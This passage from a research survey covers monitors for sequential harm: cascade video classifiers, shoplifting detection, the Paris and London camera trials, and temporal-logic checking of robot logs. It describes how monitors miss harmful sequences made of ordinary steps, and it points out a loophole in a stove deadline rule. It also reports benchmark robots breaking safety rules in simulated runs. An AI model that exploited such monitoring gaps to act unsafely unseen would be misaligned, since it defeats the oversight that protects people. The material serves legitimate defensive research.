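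*SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to recorded clips. A model with 2 billion parameters processes at most one frame per second of video, and a small classifier uses the model's internal numbers to choose between "safe" and six types of violation. If the classifier's confidence is at least 0.9, its answer is final. Otherwise, a second program writes a caption for each frame, and the model reasons step by step from the video, the captions and the classifier's scores.

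On a test set of AI-generated videos, the fast path alone averaged 73.1% accuracy across the seven categories and took about 0.04 seconds per video. The slow path averaged 76.7% and took 5.02 seconds. The combined system matched the slow path's 76.7% in 1.76 seconds, which suggests that about a third of the videos went to the slow path. GPT-5.4 scored 59.1%, but SafeLens had the advantage of training on labelled videos from the same dataset project.

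Much of SafeLens's lead came from catching more violations, but this also brought more false alarms. It misclassified 20.5% of the safe videos, compared with 9.2% for GPT-5.4 and 12.4% for its own fast path. That false alarm rate would be a serious problem on a platform where most videos are safe.

### Sequences that never trigger a closer look

A cascade catches harm only if both stages do their part:

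P(caught) = P(first stage escalates) × P(second stage recognises the harm, given escalation)

If the first stage judges each moment separately and every moment looks ordinary, the first factor is close to zero. Improving the second model doesn't help, because it never receives the video.

Wang and colleagues' detector uses a model to judge whether each window looks abnormal overall and whether anything is visibly moving. It checks for forceful contact between people or with objects only if the model leans towards judging the window abnormal overall. The detector carries scores over from the two preceding windows, but it uses them to fill brief dips in an event that already looks abnormal, so a run of ordinary windows gives it no evidence to carry forward.

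In Chen and colleagues' system, the fast stage arranges four frames from one second in a two-by-two grid and uses a small model to score whether the picture shows an anomaly. A high score triggers the large model and also protects the frames from compression, in a store with room for eight. If a shopper hides an item and the frames score low, the system doesn't call the large model or protect the frames. By the time the shopper reaches the tills, the large model may have no usable evidence, even if something later triggers it.

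The design works well on average. On UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos, it cut calls to the large model from 34,670 to 15,955 and achieved an AUC of 88.4%, compared with 85.3% for a trained version of the large model running all the time. These averages don't separate crimes that look abnormal within one second from those that don't.

SafeLens is less exposed to this problem because its fast path processes frames from the whole clip together. But it escalates a clip only when its confidence is low, so a confident "safe" is final. In one respect, this makes deceptive sequences harder for it than ambiguous ones, because clear footage of ordinary steps may not be escalated the way a blurred video of a possibly injured person would be.

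### Audits, combined triggers and reviews

Random checks are the simplest remedy because they don't depend on the first stage's output, but they are very inefficient as the main defence. In Cao and colleagues' test, checking random chunks used 40.3 frames per benign stream, half of the total, and still left 7.69 harmful frames. The cascade did better with an eighth as many frames.

Random audits are more useful for finding out what the cascade misses. If reviewers check 1,000 random five-second windows that the first stage passed and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But one camera produces 17,280 such windows a day, so the result is still consistent with up to 52 harmful ones a day. When harm depends on the order of events, reviewers would also have to follow whole visits, because they could see the concealment and the walk past the tills separately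 without noticing a theft. If one shopper in a thousand steals, auditing 100 visits a day would turn up one theft every ten days on average.

A first stage can also look for combinations of events instead of harmful-looking moments. It might report "item into bag", "payment" and "past the tills", and call the large model when the first and last occur without a payment between them. Each event is common, but the combination should be much rarer. Paza's trigger is a simple version of this, but Yagersew had not measured how many thefts it would miss. A combined trigger fails if the tracker breaks or the first stage misses any of the events.

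Periodic review is less rigid, because a large model can reread the whole record without waiting for a particular combination. In *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar approach to finished recordings. Their model scans the whole video, inspects more frames from a suspicious stretch, and can correct itself if it chose the wrong part. They report better accuracy and speed than with their earlier fixed-step method. But the first scan still has to find the right stretch, and in a live stream the review would have to happen before the shopper leaves.

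StreamLoG, by Kim and colleagues, uses a different trigger to decide when a model should consult its memory. It compares the model's internal representation of a question with and without the most recent frames. If the two are nearly the same, the recent frames probably don't contain the answer, so the system retrieves older ones, even if nothing looks harmful. With the same stored memory, the model answered both the past and the present question correctly for 22.0% of the videos with this trigger, compared with 8.4% when it never retrieved older frames, 18.4% when it always did, and 16.1% when it did so at random but as often as with the trigger.

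A shop could use this by asking the same question about everyone who reaches the tills, such as whether the person has put anything in a bag and not paid for it. This doesn't rely on a suspicious moment, but it requires one query per customer. The accuracy would also have to be far higher. Even if StreamLoG had always made the better choice about whether to look back, it would have answered both questions correctly for only 28.9% of the videos.

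## What surveillance footage shows

Most of the tests of frame order and memory used clips that researchers had selected or generated. Ordinary surveillance footage is harder because people are small in the picture, shelves and crowds hide them, and hours pass without any harm. Researchers usually compare detectors on a few public sets of such footage. Shoplifting has its own datasets. Operators in France and London have also tried detectors on live cameras.

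### The standard datasets, and how detectors learn from them

UCF-Crime consists of 1,900 long, unedited videos from online sources, 128 hours in all. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) lists 950 of them under 13 types of event, from burglary and arson to road accidents. The rest show normal activity. Fifty of the videos show shoplifting and average 3.6 minutes. XD-Violence is a collection of violent events with sound, and ShanghaiTech shows normal and unusual behaviour on a campus.

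*Advancing Adaptive Multi-Stage Video Anomaly Reasoning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two traditional ways to train a detector. Semi-supervised methods learn what normal footage looks like and flag departures from it, but no training set covers everything normal. Weakly supervised methods also learn from abnormal videos, with one label per video, so people don't have to mark the exact frames of every crime. The UCF-Crime paper used a weakly supervised method called multiple-instance ranking.

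The method treats each video as a bag of short segments. The label "abnormal" means that at least one segment in the bag is abnormal, without specifying which, and "normal" means that none is. A network gives every segment a score between 0 and 1. Training then takes one abnormal video, with segments a₁, a₂ and so on, and one normal video, with segments n₁, n₂ and so on, and compares only their highest scores. In its basic form, the loss is

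L = max(0, 1 − maxᵢ s(aᵢ) + maxⱼ s(nⱼ))

Training adjusts the network to make L smaller, which raises the top score in the abnormal video and lowers the top score in the normal one, then repeats this with another pair of videos. Lowering the normal video's top score is always correct, because nothing in that video should score high. But if the top-scoring segment in the abnormal video doesn't contain the abnormal event, training raises the score of the wrong segment.

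Here are some invented scores for a shoplifting video that ends with a guard stopping the thief:

| Segment | Score |
|---|---|
| Takes item from shelf | 0.2 |
| Puts item in bag | 0.3 |
| Walks past the tills | 0.1 |
| Guard grabs the thief's arm | 0.6 |

Suppose the highest score in the normal video is 0.5, for a customer putting a phone in a bag. The loss is 1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9, and it depends only on the scores for the struggle with the guard and the customer's phone. Training therefore raises the score for a struggle but doesn't directly affect the scores for the three steps of the theft. It may lower the score for hiding an item, because that looks much like putting a phone in a bag. Over many videos, the network learns to detect the single moment that best separates the two sets of videos, and a struggle separates them better than a walk past the tills.

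Taking the top segment also ignores the order of segments if the network scores each one separately, just as taking the top frame ignores the order of frames. The network can still learn the order of events within a segment, because each segment is a short clip. It can also learn longer sequences if it compares segments before scoring them, but training on the label encourages this only when no single segment is enough to tell the videos apart.

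Newer detectors avoid this training by having general models describe the footage and score the descriptions. *MoG-VLM* (Dawoud, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 84.3% on UCF-Crime, 91.9% on XD-Violence and 79.0% on ShanghaiTech with such a system, though pooled AUCs like these can overstate a detector's performance. The system analyzes more frames where it finds unusual movement, which the researchers expect fights, explosions and collisions to produce.

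This saves computation but is poorly suited to detecting theft. The system measures movement by the 90th percentile of change in the picture's pixels. If a thief's hand and bag fill less than a tenth of the picture and the rest is still, the 90th percentile falls among the still pixels, so the measure barely rises. The system rechecks earlier frames when one frame scores high, but the frames of a quiet theft may never score high. Its main protection is a second model that describes short windows of video at regular intervals, whether or not anything is moving.

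Cavasin and colleagues built a tool for police that doesn't use the order of frames. It checks one frame a second, each separately, for acts such as fighting. The most reliable of four small models flagged something in over 66% of the videos and cut the footage an investigator would need to review by more than 85%. This could help someone searching for a fight in a long recording, but most single frames don't reliably show whether someone is shoplifting.

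### Asking a general model whether a clip is abnormal

AUC measures how well a detector ranks footage, but a monitor has to decide when to raise an alarm. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) tested those decisions. They cut the test videos of ShanghaiTech and CHAD, a surveillance dataset with sharper pictures, into clips of one, two or three seconds. For each clip, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 1 for abnormal or 0 for normal. A clip counted as abnormal if any of its frames was abnormal.

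The researchers tested 13 differently worded prompts, each with and without a list of the dataset's abnormal events, such as fighting or theft. Without the list, the model was usually right when it raised an alarm but rarely raised one. On ShanghaiTech, precision was mostly 90% or more, while recall ranged from 0.7% to 17.8%.

Naming the events helped a lot. The table shows the best prompt for each dataset, at the clip length where that prompt performed best. F1 combines precision and recall and equals the Home Office's formula with α set to 1.

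| Dataset and clip length | List of events | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, 3 seconds | No | 100% | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| ShanghaiTech, 3 seconds | Yes | 81.2% | 53.3% | 0.64 |
| CHAD, 2 seconds | No | 92.9% | 2.1% | 0.04 |
| CHAD, 2 seconds | Yes | 90.2% | 33.6% | 0.48 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the model could detect the events but lacked guidance on what to look for, which fits the size of the improvement. As they point out, running may be normal in a park and suspicious in a restricted area, so the images alone don't determine what counts as abnormal. The model also output only a 1 or a 0, so the researchers couldn't lower a threshold to catch more events. It may have ranked the clips fairly well and still labeled almost all of them normal.

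Even with the best results, a monitor would miss nearly half of the abnormal clips on one dataset and two-thirds on the other. F1 also depends on how common abnormal clips are. If they made up 40% of a test set, a program that flagged every clip would score 0.57, so an F1 of 0.64 isn't high in itself.

When the events were named, all 13 prompts had higher F1 scores on ShanghaiTech with three-second clips than with one-second clips, by 0.03 to 0.17, but ten of the 13 did worse on CHAD with the longer clips. This comparison doesn't cleanly test whether extra time helps, because a longer clip has more chances to include an abnormal frame, so changing the length also changes how many clips count as abnormal.

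The number of frames in a clip may matter more than its length in seconds. Yao and colleagues chose Gemini because it accepts video directly, which they expected to preserve motion. But Gemini samples one frame per second by default, and they mention no other setting. If they used the default, the model received about one frame from a one-second clip and about three from a three-second clip. Some of these results would then be weak evidence of how the model handles events over time.

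Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is also a light, low-cost model from 2025, and the several generations of stronger models Google has released since may well catch far more. A three-second clip would still be too short for any model to connect someone hiding an item with that person later walking past the tills.

### Shoplifting in a real shop

The largest test on real shoplifting uses RetailS, the dataset introduced in *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection*. Six cameras in an American shop recorded customers for ten days at 15 frames a second, and software turned each person into a moving skeleton of 17 points. This produced 19,971,589 frames for training, all of normal shopping without theft.

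The researchers tested detectors on 53 real thefts from the shop's records and on 898 that they staged in the same shop, at 15 different shelves. The detectors learn normal movement and give high scores to anything unlike it. The table gives each one's AUC after training on RetailS:

| Detector | Staged thefts | Real thefts |
|---|---|---|
| STG-NF | 87.2% | 63.2% |
| TSGAD | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| SPARTA | 74.9% | 58.2% |

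The best result on real thefts was 63%, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance and too low for a shop to rely on. Staged thefts alone would have made the detectors look much better, since the best one reached 87% on them. This is also a reason for caution about Paza, the shop system from earlier sections, because Yagersew tested its language model only on staged clips.

The researchers attribute the gap to differences in camera position, shop layout and shoppers' behaviour. Real thieves also try to look like ordinary customers, while people staging a theft risk nothing if someone notices. The staged thefts were spread evenly over five ways of hiding goods, but real thieves most often hid them in their trousers. The paper gives no separate results for the five methods, so it can't show which is hardest to tell from shopping.

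A lack of normal examples was evidently not the main problem, since training on many more made little difference. The earlier PoseLift dataset has 53,353 normal training frames, and RetailS has about 374 times as many. Training on RetailS instead of PoseLift raised STG-NF's AUC on real thefts from 61.4% to 63.2% and slightly lowered its AUC on staged ones.

The detectors process windows of 24 frames, or 1.6 seconds. A window can show a hand going from a shelf to a pocket, but it is too short to show someone choosing an item, carrying it to another aisle, hiding it and leaving. The detectors can't check whether the person later paid or put the item back, or distinguish a customer who always carries goods in a bag from one who does it once and looks around first.

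The labels have the same limit, because PoseLift's annotators marked the act of hiding goods as theft and ordinary shopping behaviour as normal, according to *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security*. PoseLift has 1,500 theft frames from 43 incidents, an average of 2.3 seconds each, and real thefts in RetailS average 2.4 seconds. The researchers also limited the RetailS data to areas around the shelves. A detector with a perfect score would therefore have found every concealment, including any by a customer who was about to pay.

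Commercial systems appear to have a similar aim. Veesion, which Yagersew describes as the market leader with more than 5,000 shops, says it detects "high-risk gestures that precede theft". Such an alert can still be useful if it prompts staff to offer help or watch the tills. But it isn't evidence of theft, and a shop that treats it as evidence will stop customers who intended to pay.

The RetailS researchers also retrained the detectors once or twice a day on the shop's recent footage. This beat one-off training in 91.6% of comparisons. The system selects new training frames that the current detector scores as normal. If the detector misses a subtle concealment, those frames become an example of normal shopping and may make the next one harder to catch. The researchers limit this effect by keeping the threshold fixed and adding known staged thefts to every round, but detectors already catch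 that kind of theft more easily.

### Algorithmic cameras at the Paris Olympics

Live trials test detectors on whatever passes the camera. A French law of May 2023 allowed software to analyse security camera footage at large events, including the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, and set up an independent committee to evaluate the results. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025) covers the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes.

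| Behaviour | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 21% |
| Entering a forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 26% |
| Crowding | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 12% |
| Crowding | Police, Paralympics | 401 | 10% |
| Moving the wrong way | Police, Paralympics | 21 | 0% |
| Sudden crowd movement | Police, Paralympics | 2 | 0% |
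| Fire | Police, Paralympics | 7 | 43% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 67% |

At first glance, the table suggests that detectors do well on behaviours visible in one frame and badly on those that take time. A single frame can show a packed platform or a person on the railway tracks, but it can't show that a bag's owner has left and not come back. Bag abandonment had by far the most false alerts among the behaviours with large numbers.

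The causes of the false alerts don't fit that explanation very well. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 168 were false. In 94 cases, the software had mistaken station furniture for luggage, and in 35 it had reacted to puddles, reflections, changes in light and the like. So in about three-quarters of the false alerts, the software had failed to recognise what was in the picture. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were about cleaning equipment. Only 21 of the 270 alerts concerned something SNCF thought worth checking.

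A longer memory might still have prevented some of these errors, since a bench that has stood in the same place since morning isn't luggage that someone has just put down. Furniture and puddles would rarely be mistaken for abandoned luggage if the software required a person to arrive with the object and leave without it. That rule would use the order of events, whereas the French rule relied mainly on an object with nobody beside it.

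Detecting wrong-way movement takes at least two frames, because one can't show which way someone is walking, but this caused little trouble. The police recorded no false alerts among 21. The committee's members found that a single step in the wrong direction could set off the alarm. Software seems well able to detect this kind of movement, since it can measure direction in a second or so without keeping track of who anyone is.

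The software had a more basic difficulty with abandoned bags, because it couldn't tell people apart. If the owner walked away and a stranger stopped next to the bag, the software treated the bag as attended. According to the Comité d'évaluation, it usually detected luggage correctly when the surrounding area was empty, which is rare in a busy station. It also treated attended bags as abandoned when the owner was sitting down, partly hidden by the luggage or just outside the picture. The Home Office's definition of an abandoned bag depends on the link between the bag and its owner, which this software didn't track.

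The software would miss the bag if a stranger stood by it, and the trial hardly measured such misses. Counting them requires people to watch the same footage and record the events the software didn't flag. The operators rarely did this, although the committee asked for checks on samples of footage and would have liked staff to leave objects or enter forbidden areas on purpose. SNCF compared its alerts with its own incident reports and found no missed events among those the trial cameras had been set up to detect. None of the cameras set up to detect crowds could have detected the overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024.

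The French figures therefore measure precision but provide almost no information about recall. Precision also depends on how the operators configured the software. Several set high thresholds to avoid disturbing staff, such as five people per square metre for a crowd. RATP set the speed threshold for sudden crowd movement so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics.

The detectors for fires and falls did badly even though a single frame can show flames or a person on the ground. The fire detectors reacted to car headlights, flashing police lights, illuminated signs and sunlight on fountains. The police dropped the fall detector before the Games because it confused people with objects of a similar size. In Cannes, the software once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground.

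Falls were hard to detect partly because the detector looked for the result of a fall and not the fall itself. Someone asleep on the pavement may be lying in the same position as someone who has just collapsed, but the preceding few seconds would show how each person got there. The committee identifies the main difficulty as distinguishing people who had fallen from people who had chosen to lie down.

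Only Cannes tested a gun detector. At the film festival, the detector raised false alarms when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some police officers' guns. By the Christmas market, after the city had chosen cameras mounted lower and adjusted the settings, it detected soldiers' guns, children's toy pistols and an unsharpened katana. It still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons. Better camera placement and setup had clearly helped, which is a reason not to treat any of these figures as fixed properties of a detector.

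Few alerts led to action. The detectors at the Cannes festival produced 37,194 alarms in total. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. RATP passed only 14 of its 1,569 correct Olympic alerts to its command post. The Paris police intervened once because of the software, and SNCF intervened three times during the Olympics and once during the Paralympics. The numbers from the Games are low partly because unusually many police and staff were present, and they were often already at the scene when an alert arrived.

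Politicians and campaigners drew different conclusions from these results. In *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, an article in the magazine of France's Human Rights League, Dumortier (2026) emphasises that the cameras did not contribute significantly to security at the Games. The French Sénat judged the results too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it, and noted that all four operators supported the system. A report by the Assemblée nationale discusses another trial for the 2030 Winter Games. A second trial would be much more informative if it counted missed events.

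### A year at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) ran a longer trial at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023, using the station's existing cameras, which were about 20 years old. TfL's *Smart Stations* reports that the system generated over 44,000 alerts. About 19,000 went to station supervisors, and the other 25,000, mostly about fare evasion, were only for analysis.

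Several alerts for supervisors depended on a timer. TfL chose some of the time limits to match behaviour that had preceded suicide attempts on its network.

| Trigger | Time limit | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Standing over the yellow line | 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| Sitting on a bench | 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Loitering in a safeguarding area | 10 minutes | 433 |
| Loitering in the ticket hall | 15 minutes | 20 |
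| Leaning over the platform edge | None | 39 |

These numbers show that the system could apply a time limit on live cameras, but they don't measure how often it did so correctly. They include TfL's own rehearsals of each behaviour, and TfL gives no separate error rate for any of the timed triggers. Direct sunlight caused errors, and shadows over the benches affected some detectors. Staff acted on some of the alerts, and more than 300 led to an extra announcement asking passengers to stand behind the yellow line.

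TfL's slides give an overall error rate of only 1%, based on the alerts staff marked as invalid. That rate is hard to believe. One percent of the 19,000 alerts to supervisors would be about 190, but the trigger for unfolded bikes and e-scooters alone produced 644 alerts. TfL turned that trigger off because the trigger couldn't distinguish e-scooters from children's scooters and was causing large numbers of false alerts. Staff probably ignored many false alerts or marked them as needing no action.

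Some alerts were also correct but useless. The system raised over 7,000 alerts about people entering closed areas, but many of these people were train drivers. TfL removed one gate from the system after the detector flagged the driver every time a train ended its journey there. As in France, the detector recognised a person in a forbidden place but had no context showing that the person was allowed there.

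TfL also wanted to detect aggression but didn't have enough examples to train a detector, so it used raised arms as a substitute. This produced 66 alerts in a year with no reported workplace violence. Staff who felt threatened could also raise their arms to call for help, a sensible use of the detector. But one frame can show a raised arm, and aggression often builds through movements and responses that don't include one. The French fall detector relied on the same kind of substitute.

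Fare evasion was the closest thing in the trial to harm made up of harmless-looking events. One form is tailgating, when two people pass through a gate that opened for one. The system detected this movement but also flagged parents walking through with their children, and alerts jumped at school travel times. The movement was the same in both cases, so following it more closely would not have helped. TfL fixed the problem by having the system ignore anyone shorter than the gate.

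For fare evasion and some other triggers, the system saved three pictures taken one second apart, which gave staff a better idea of what had happened than a single picture would. TfL's team also watched hours of recordings to find fare evaders the system had missed, then used those cases to improve it. Fare evasion alerts rose sharply afterwards, and the total reached more than 26,000. The early version must have missed a great deal, but TfL doesn't say how much the final version missed.

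Staff attention also limited the value of the alerts. Even a correct alert about someone spending too long at a platform edge can only help if somebody reads it within minutes. Supervisors acknowledged 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which included those about the yellow line and benches. They acknowledged some alerts hours or days late, so TfL made the system close them automatically after an hour.

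### The privacy cost of following people for longer

An obvious remedy for many of the failures in these trials is to keep a record of who did what. A monitor could then link a bag to its owner, hidden goods to a later payment, and a driver to a uniform seen a minute earlier. But each link means keeping information about people who have mostly done nothing wrong. To connect hidden goods with a failure to pay, a shop has to track every customer who uses a bag, usually across several cameras.

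The London trial shows how a safety system can expand into one for identifying and prosecuting individuals. At the start, TfL promised to blur all faces, to use no facial recognition and to keep pictures for 14 days. After six months, it extended the trial to catch people who repeatedly avoided paying. It stopped blurring the faces of suspected fare evaders, and asked for a way to link incidents involving the same person and keep their pictures for longer. Staff were meant to identify repeat offenders by eye, but they submitted too few reports to build any cases before the trial ended.

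In France, the Comité d'évaluation describes privacy concerns among public authorities, associations and academics, especially about systems that process biometric data or recognise faces. It also discusses fears of the same kind of expansion, with the trial as a first step towards more intrusive systems.

The operators reply that people can't watch all the existing cameras. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and only a few dozen people to monitor them. Its software directs their attention to a particular picture, and a person decides what to do. The committee concluded that the trial, as designed and carried out, did not infringe civil liberties. The software in the trial couldn't identify anyone, so this conclusion can't settle whether a system that follows people between cameras would be acceptable.

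Blurring is one possible compromise. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, measured its cost with four small open models that had to detect fights in real videos:

| Privacy filter | Change in accuracy | Change in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred faces | −1.8 to −5.0 points | +2.0 to +10.5 points |
| Artificial faces | −1.0 to −4.5 points | −5.5 to +7.0 points |
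| Artificial whole bodies | −4.0 to −11.3 points | −6.5 to +11.0 points |

Blurring faces reduced accuracy only slightly, though it raised the false-positive rate by about ten points for two of the models. Replacing whole bodies reduced accuracy the most. Benschop and colleagues attribute this to inconsistencies in the altered video, which would presumably also make it harder to follow one person over time. Fights are large and obvious, so these figures may understate how much these alterations would hinder detection of a small movement such as hiding a watch.

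Recording only people's poses removes much more information. The shoplifting researchers prefer skeletons to video because skeletons conceal faces and clothing and may reduce bias based on race, gender or dress. They also argue that using skeletons doesn't make detection worse. On ShanghaiTech, the pose-based methods they cite have AUCs of 83.4% to 85.9%, compared with 83.8% to 85.2% for methods that use the full picture.

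That comparison doesn't settle the matter for shops, because while many unusual events on a campus change how people move, a theft also depends on what is in someone's hand, and a skeleton doesn't include the item. Poses also make it harder to recognise the same customer on another camera, because they leave out clothing. This protects customers from being followed around the shop, but it also prevents the monitor from connecting what a customer does at the shelf with what they do at the tills.

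How long a system must be able to recognise someone depends on the harm. An abandoned-bag detector needs to link a bag to its owner for a few minutes, and could use a temporary label that it deletes when the owner returns. A theft detector needs a label for one visit and could delete it at payment. Detecting a repeat fare evader requires recognising the same person weeks later, which is not possible with a temporary label.

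## Checking the logs of robots and other embodied agents

Embodied agents are AI systems that act through a real or simulated body. Most of those tested so far are household robots that language models control in simulated kitchens. A system monitoring shop cameras has to work out who is who before it can link two events. Checking a robot's own log mostly avoids that problem, because the log records one robot's actions in order.

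### What a log holds, and what it gets wrong

A robot's log can contain its commands, the states of objects such as stoves and doors, the exact time of each step, and the task the user asked for. Of these, a camera stream has at most the time. The task changes what counts as an omission. For example, a stove that stays on for an hour is a hazard if the user asked the robot to boil an egg, but not if the user asked it to simmer stock.

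Object states are the least reliable part. A simulator records whether its stove is on, and *SENTINEL* assumes that these labels are correct. A real robot often has to infer them from camera images. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that checks a robot's actions as it works. A vision model lists the visible objects with their names, states and materials, and short pieces of code then test the list, for example to see whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. If the vision model labels a fork as a spoon, a test for forks gives the wrong answer even if the test is well written.

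The logged commands can also differ from what the robot did. If the log contains "turn off stove" but the robot's gripper slipped on the knob, the flame is still burning. *SENTINEL* describes a simulated robot that picked up a wine bottle and then opened an overhead cabinet. The commands looked safe, but opening the cabinet with the bottle in hand caused a collision. Reversing the order might not have helped, because the open cabinet could have blocked the way to the bottle. A list of commands doesn't reveal these problems without the positions of the objects.

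### Three kinds of rule

If the log is accurate, a program can check it against temporal rules, which are formal conditions on the order or timing of events. *SafeMind*, published in September 2025, divides safety rules into factual, causal and temporal rules, which could more plainly be called state, order and time-window rules.

| Type | Example | Condition | What the monitor must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
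| State | No spinning blade while a hand is inside | The condition holds at every step | Nothing |
| Order | Release the pressure before opening the cooker | Step number of release < step number of opening | Whether the release has happened |
| Time window | Turn off the stove within two steps | The action's time falls between t₁ and t₂ | When the window began |

A formula that checks order can miss a danger when actions repeat. Suppose a robot releases the pressure in a pressure cooker, opens it, closes it, heats it again and opens it a second time. The second opening is dangerous because reheating can rebuild the pressure, but a simple comparison of step numbers passes it because the release came before both openings. The monitor should discard the earlier release whenever the cooker heats up again. A time window also needs a starting event. *SafeMind*'s formula has only fixed limits, but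 its examples count steps from another action. In one, the robot must pour oil into a pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove.

*SafeMind* tested how well six agent designs, all running on GPT-4o, followed rules written into their instructions. Every design did worst on rules that set a time window. The weakest design followed 20.4% of these and 44.4% of rules about order, while *SafeMind*'s own design followed 84.0% and 98.0%. The paper attributes the poor results on time windows to bad counting and a mismatch between plans and actions. "Boil the water" may be one step in a plan but five actions for the robot, so a two-step limit means something different in the plan than in the robot's actions.

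These figures come from an older model and depend on GPT-4, which judged whether the agents had followed the rules. If language models miscount steps when they plan, GPT-4 may have miscounted them when judging. *SafeMind* used a model as the judge because it considered free-form instructions too varied for a program to check. But once a log uses standard names for actions, a program can easily count the steps between two of them.

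### The stove rule as a small machine

In the notation of temporal logic, Wang and Wei's ten-minute rule for a robot that leaves the kitchen with the stove on is

G( (StoveOn and Away) → F[0,10] (StoveOff or InKitchen) )

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,10] means "at some point within the next ten minutes". So whenever the stove is on and the robot is away, within ten minutes either the stove must be turned off or the robot must return.

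A program can check this with a state machine, which is always in one of a few states and moves between them when certain things happen. This one needs three:

- **Clear:** the stove is off or the robot is in the kitchen. If the stove is on and the robot is away, the machine sets a deadline ten minutes ahead and moves to Counting.
- **Counting:** if the stove goes off or the robot returns in time, the machine deletes the deadline and goes back to Clear. If the deadline passes first, it moves to Broken.
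- **Broken:** the machine raises the alarm.

Here it is running over an invented log:

| Time | Log entry | Stove | Robot | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Turn on stove | On | In kitchen | Clear |
| 18:02 | Go to hall | On | Away | Counting, deadline 18:12 |
| 18:07 | Go to kitchen | On | In kitchen | Clear |
| 18:08 | Go to porch | On | Away | Counting, deadline 18:18 |
| 18:15 | Pick up parcel | On | Away | Counting, deadline 18:18 |
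| 18:21 | Put parcel in hall | On | Away | Broken since 18:18 |

Every log entry records an ordinary household action. The robot breaks the rule at 18:18, when the log has no entry, so the machine checking the log needs its own clock. If it updated only when a new entry arrived, the alarm would come three minutes late. If the walk back from the porch takes two minutes, a warning must come by 18:16 to be useful.

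The machine links the alarm to a stove that the robot lit 18 minutes earlier, yet it stores only the current states and one deadline. A video monitor would have to keep that evidence in one of the forms of memory described earlier. But the machine depends completely on the entry at 18:00. It would stay in Clear throughout if perception missed the stove being turned on, and would raise a false alarm if perception missed it being turned off.

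The rule also has a loophole, because the robot's return at 18:07 cancels the deadline even if the robot crossed the kitchen without checking the pot. A robot that entered the kitchen every nine minutes could leave the stove on all night without missing a deadline.

### Checking plans and branching runs

*SENTINEL*, which first appeared in October 2025 and now includes results for 2026 models, applies such rules at three stages. It tests whether a model can translate a safety rule from English into temporal logic, whether the model's plan satisfies the rules, and whether the robot follows them when performing the task in a simulator.

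Checking a plan is much like running the stove machine over a list of intended steps, and it can reject a dangerous plan before the robot moves. But a language model may act differently each time it attempts the same task, so a single safe run is weak evidence of safety. *SENTINEL* runs each task five times and merges the runs into a tree, where runs that begin with the same steps share a path and branch when their steps differ.

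Suppose a metal spoon is in the microwave at the start. In three runs the robot takes it out before heating the food, and in two it doesn't. The rule is

AG( MicrowaveOn → no metal inside )

where A means "on every branch". The checker finds that the rule fails and returns the branch where the robot left the spoon inside. It can also replace A with E, "on at least one branch", to ask whether the robot ever manages to heat the food. For rules like this one, the tree should reveal the same violations as checking each run separately, but the program examines shared steps only once. With 100 runs, this cut the checking time from 18 seconds to 0.82.

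Here are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Safe plans | Safe runs | Runs that were safe and completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

The drop shows that a high safety score for plans is a poor guide to what happens in a run. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the safest plans of the three but the least safe runs. The drop doesn't measure exactly how much safety the robots lost between planning and acting, because the plans and runs came from different simulators and tasks.

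Runs on long tasks were much less likely to be safe. When GPT-5 worked from text descriptions, 86.4% of its runs on short tasks were safe, but only 10.3% of its runs on long ones were. With camera images, the figures were 87.8% and 41.4%. A long run gives the agent more opportunities to break a rule, so some decline is inevitable.

*SENTINEL* also compared its checker with a language model acting as judge. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly passed 95% of the safe runs, but for nearly 83% of the unsafe runs it either passed the run or misidentified the problem. When the agent had up to three attempts to improve using each method's feedback, the share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points with the checker and 5.2 with the judge. The comparison favours the checker, because safety here means obeying the written rules and the checker applies exactly those rules. Even so, the judge's error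 rate on unsafe runs is a strong reason not to have a language model read the log when a program could do it.

Someone still has to write the rules in logic, and models don't yet do this reliably. Claude Opus 4.7's translations matched the intended rule 76.4% of the time, and GPT-5.5's 71.4%. State rules were apparently harder to translate than rules about order in time. The older GPT-5 translated 99.3% of order rules correctly but only 36.7% of state rules. Many state rules apply only under a condition, such as keeping paper away from the stove when the stove is on. Models often attached the condition to the wrong objects or left it out.

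Rules that say something must "eventually" happen are also a problem, because they set no deadline. One of *SENTINEL*'s example prompts asks for a cooking plan that finishes with the oven on, but also includes the rule that an oven, once on, must eventually be off. No finite plan can satisfy both. A time limit would make the requirement clear, but *SENTINEL* never ran its ten-minute version of the rule because the simulators don't keep time accurately enough. Its results therefore cover steps that are out of order or missing, but not missed deadlines.

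### Hazards outside the rules

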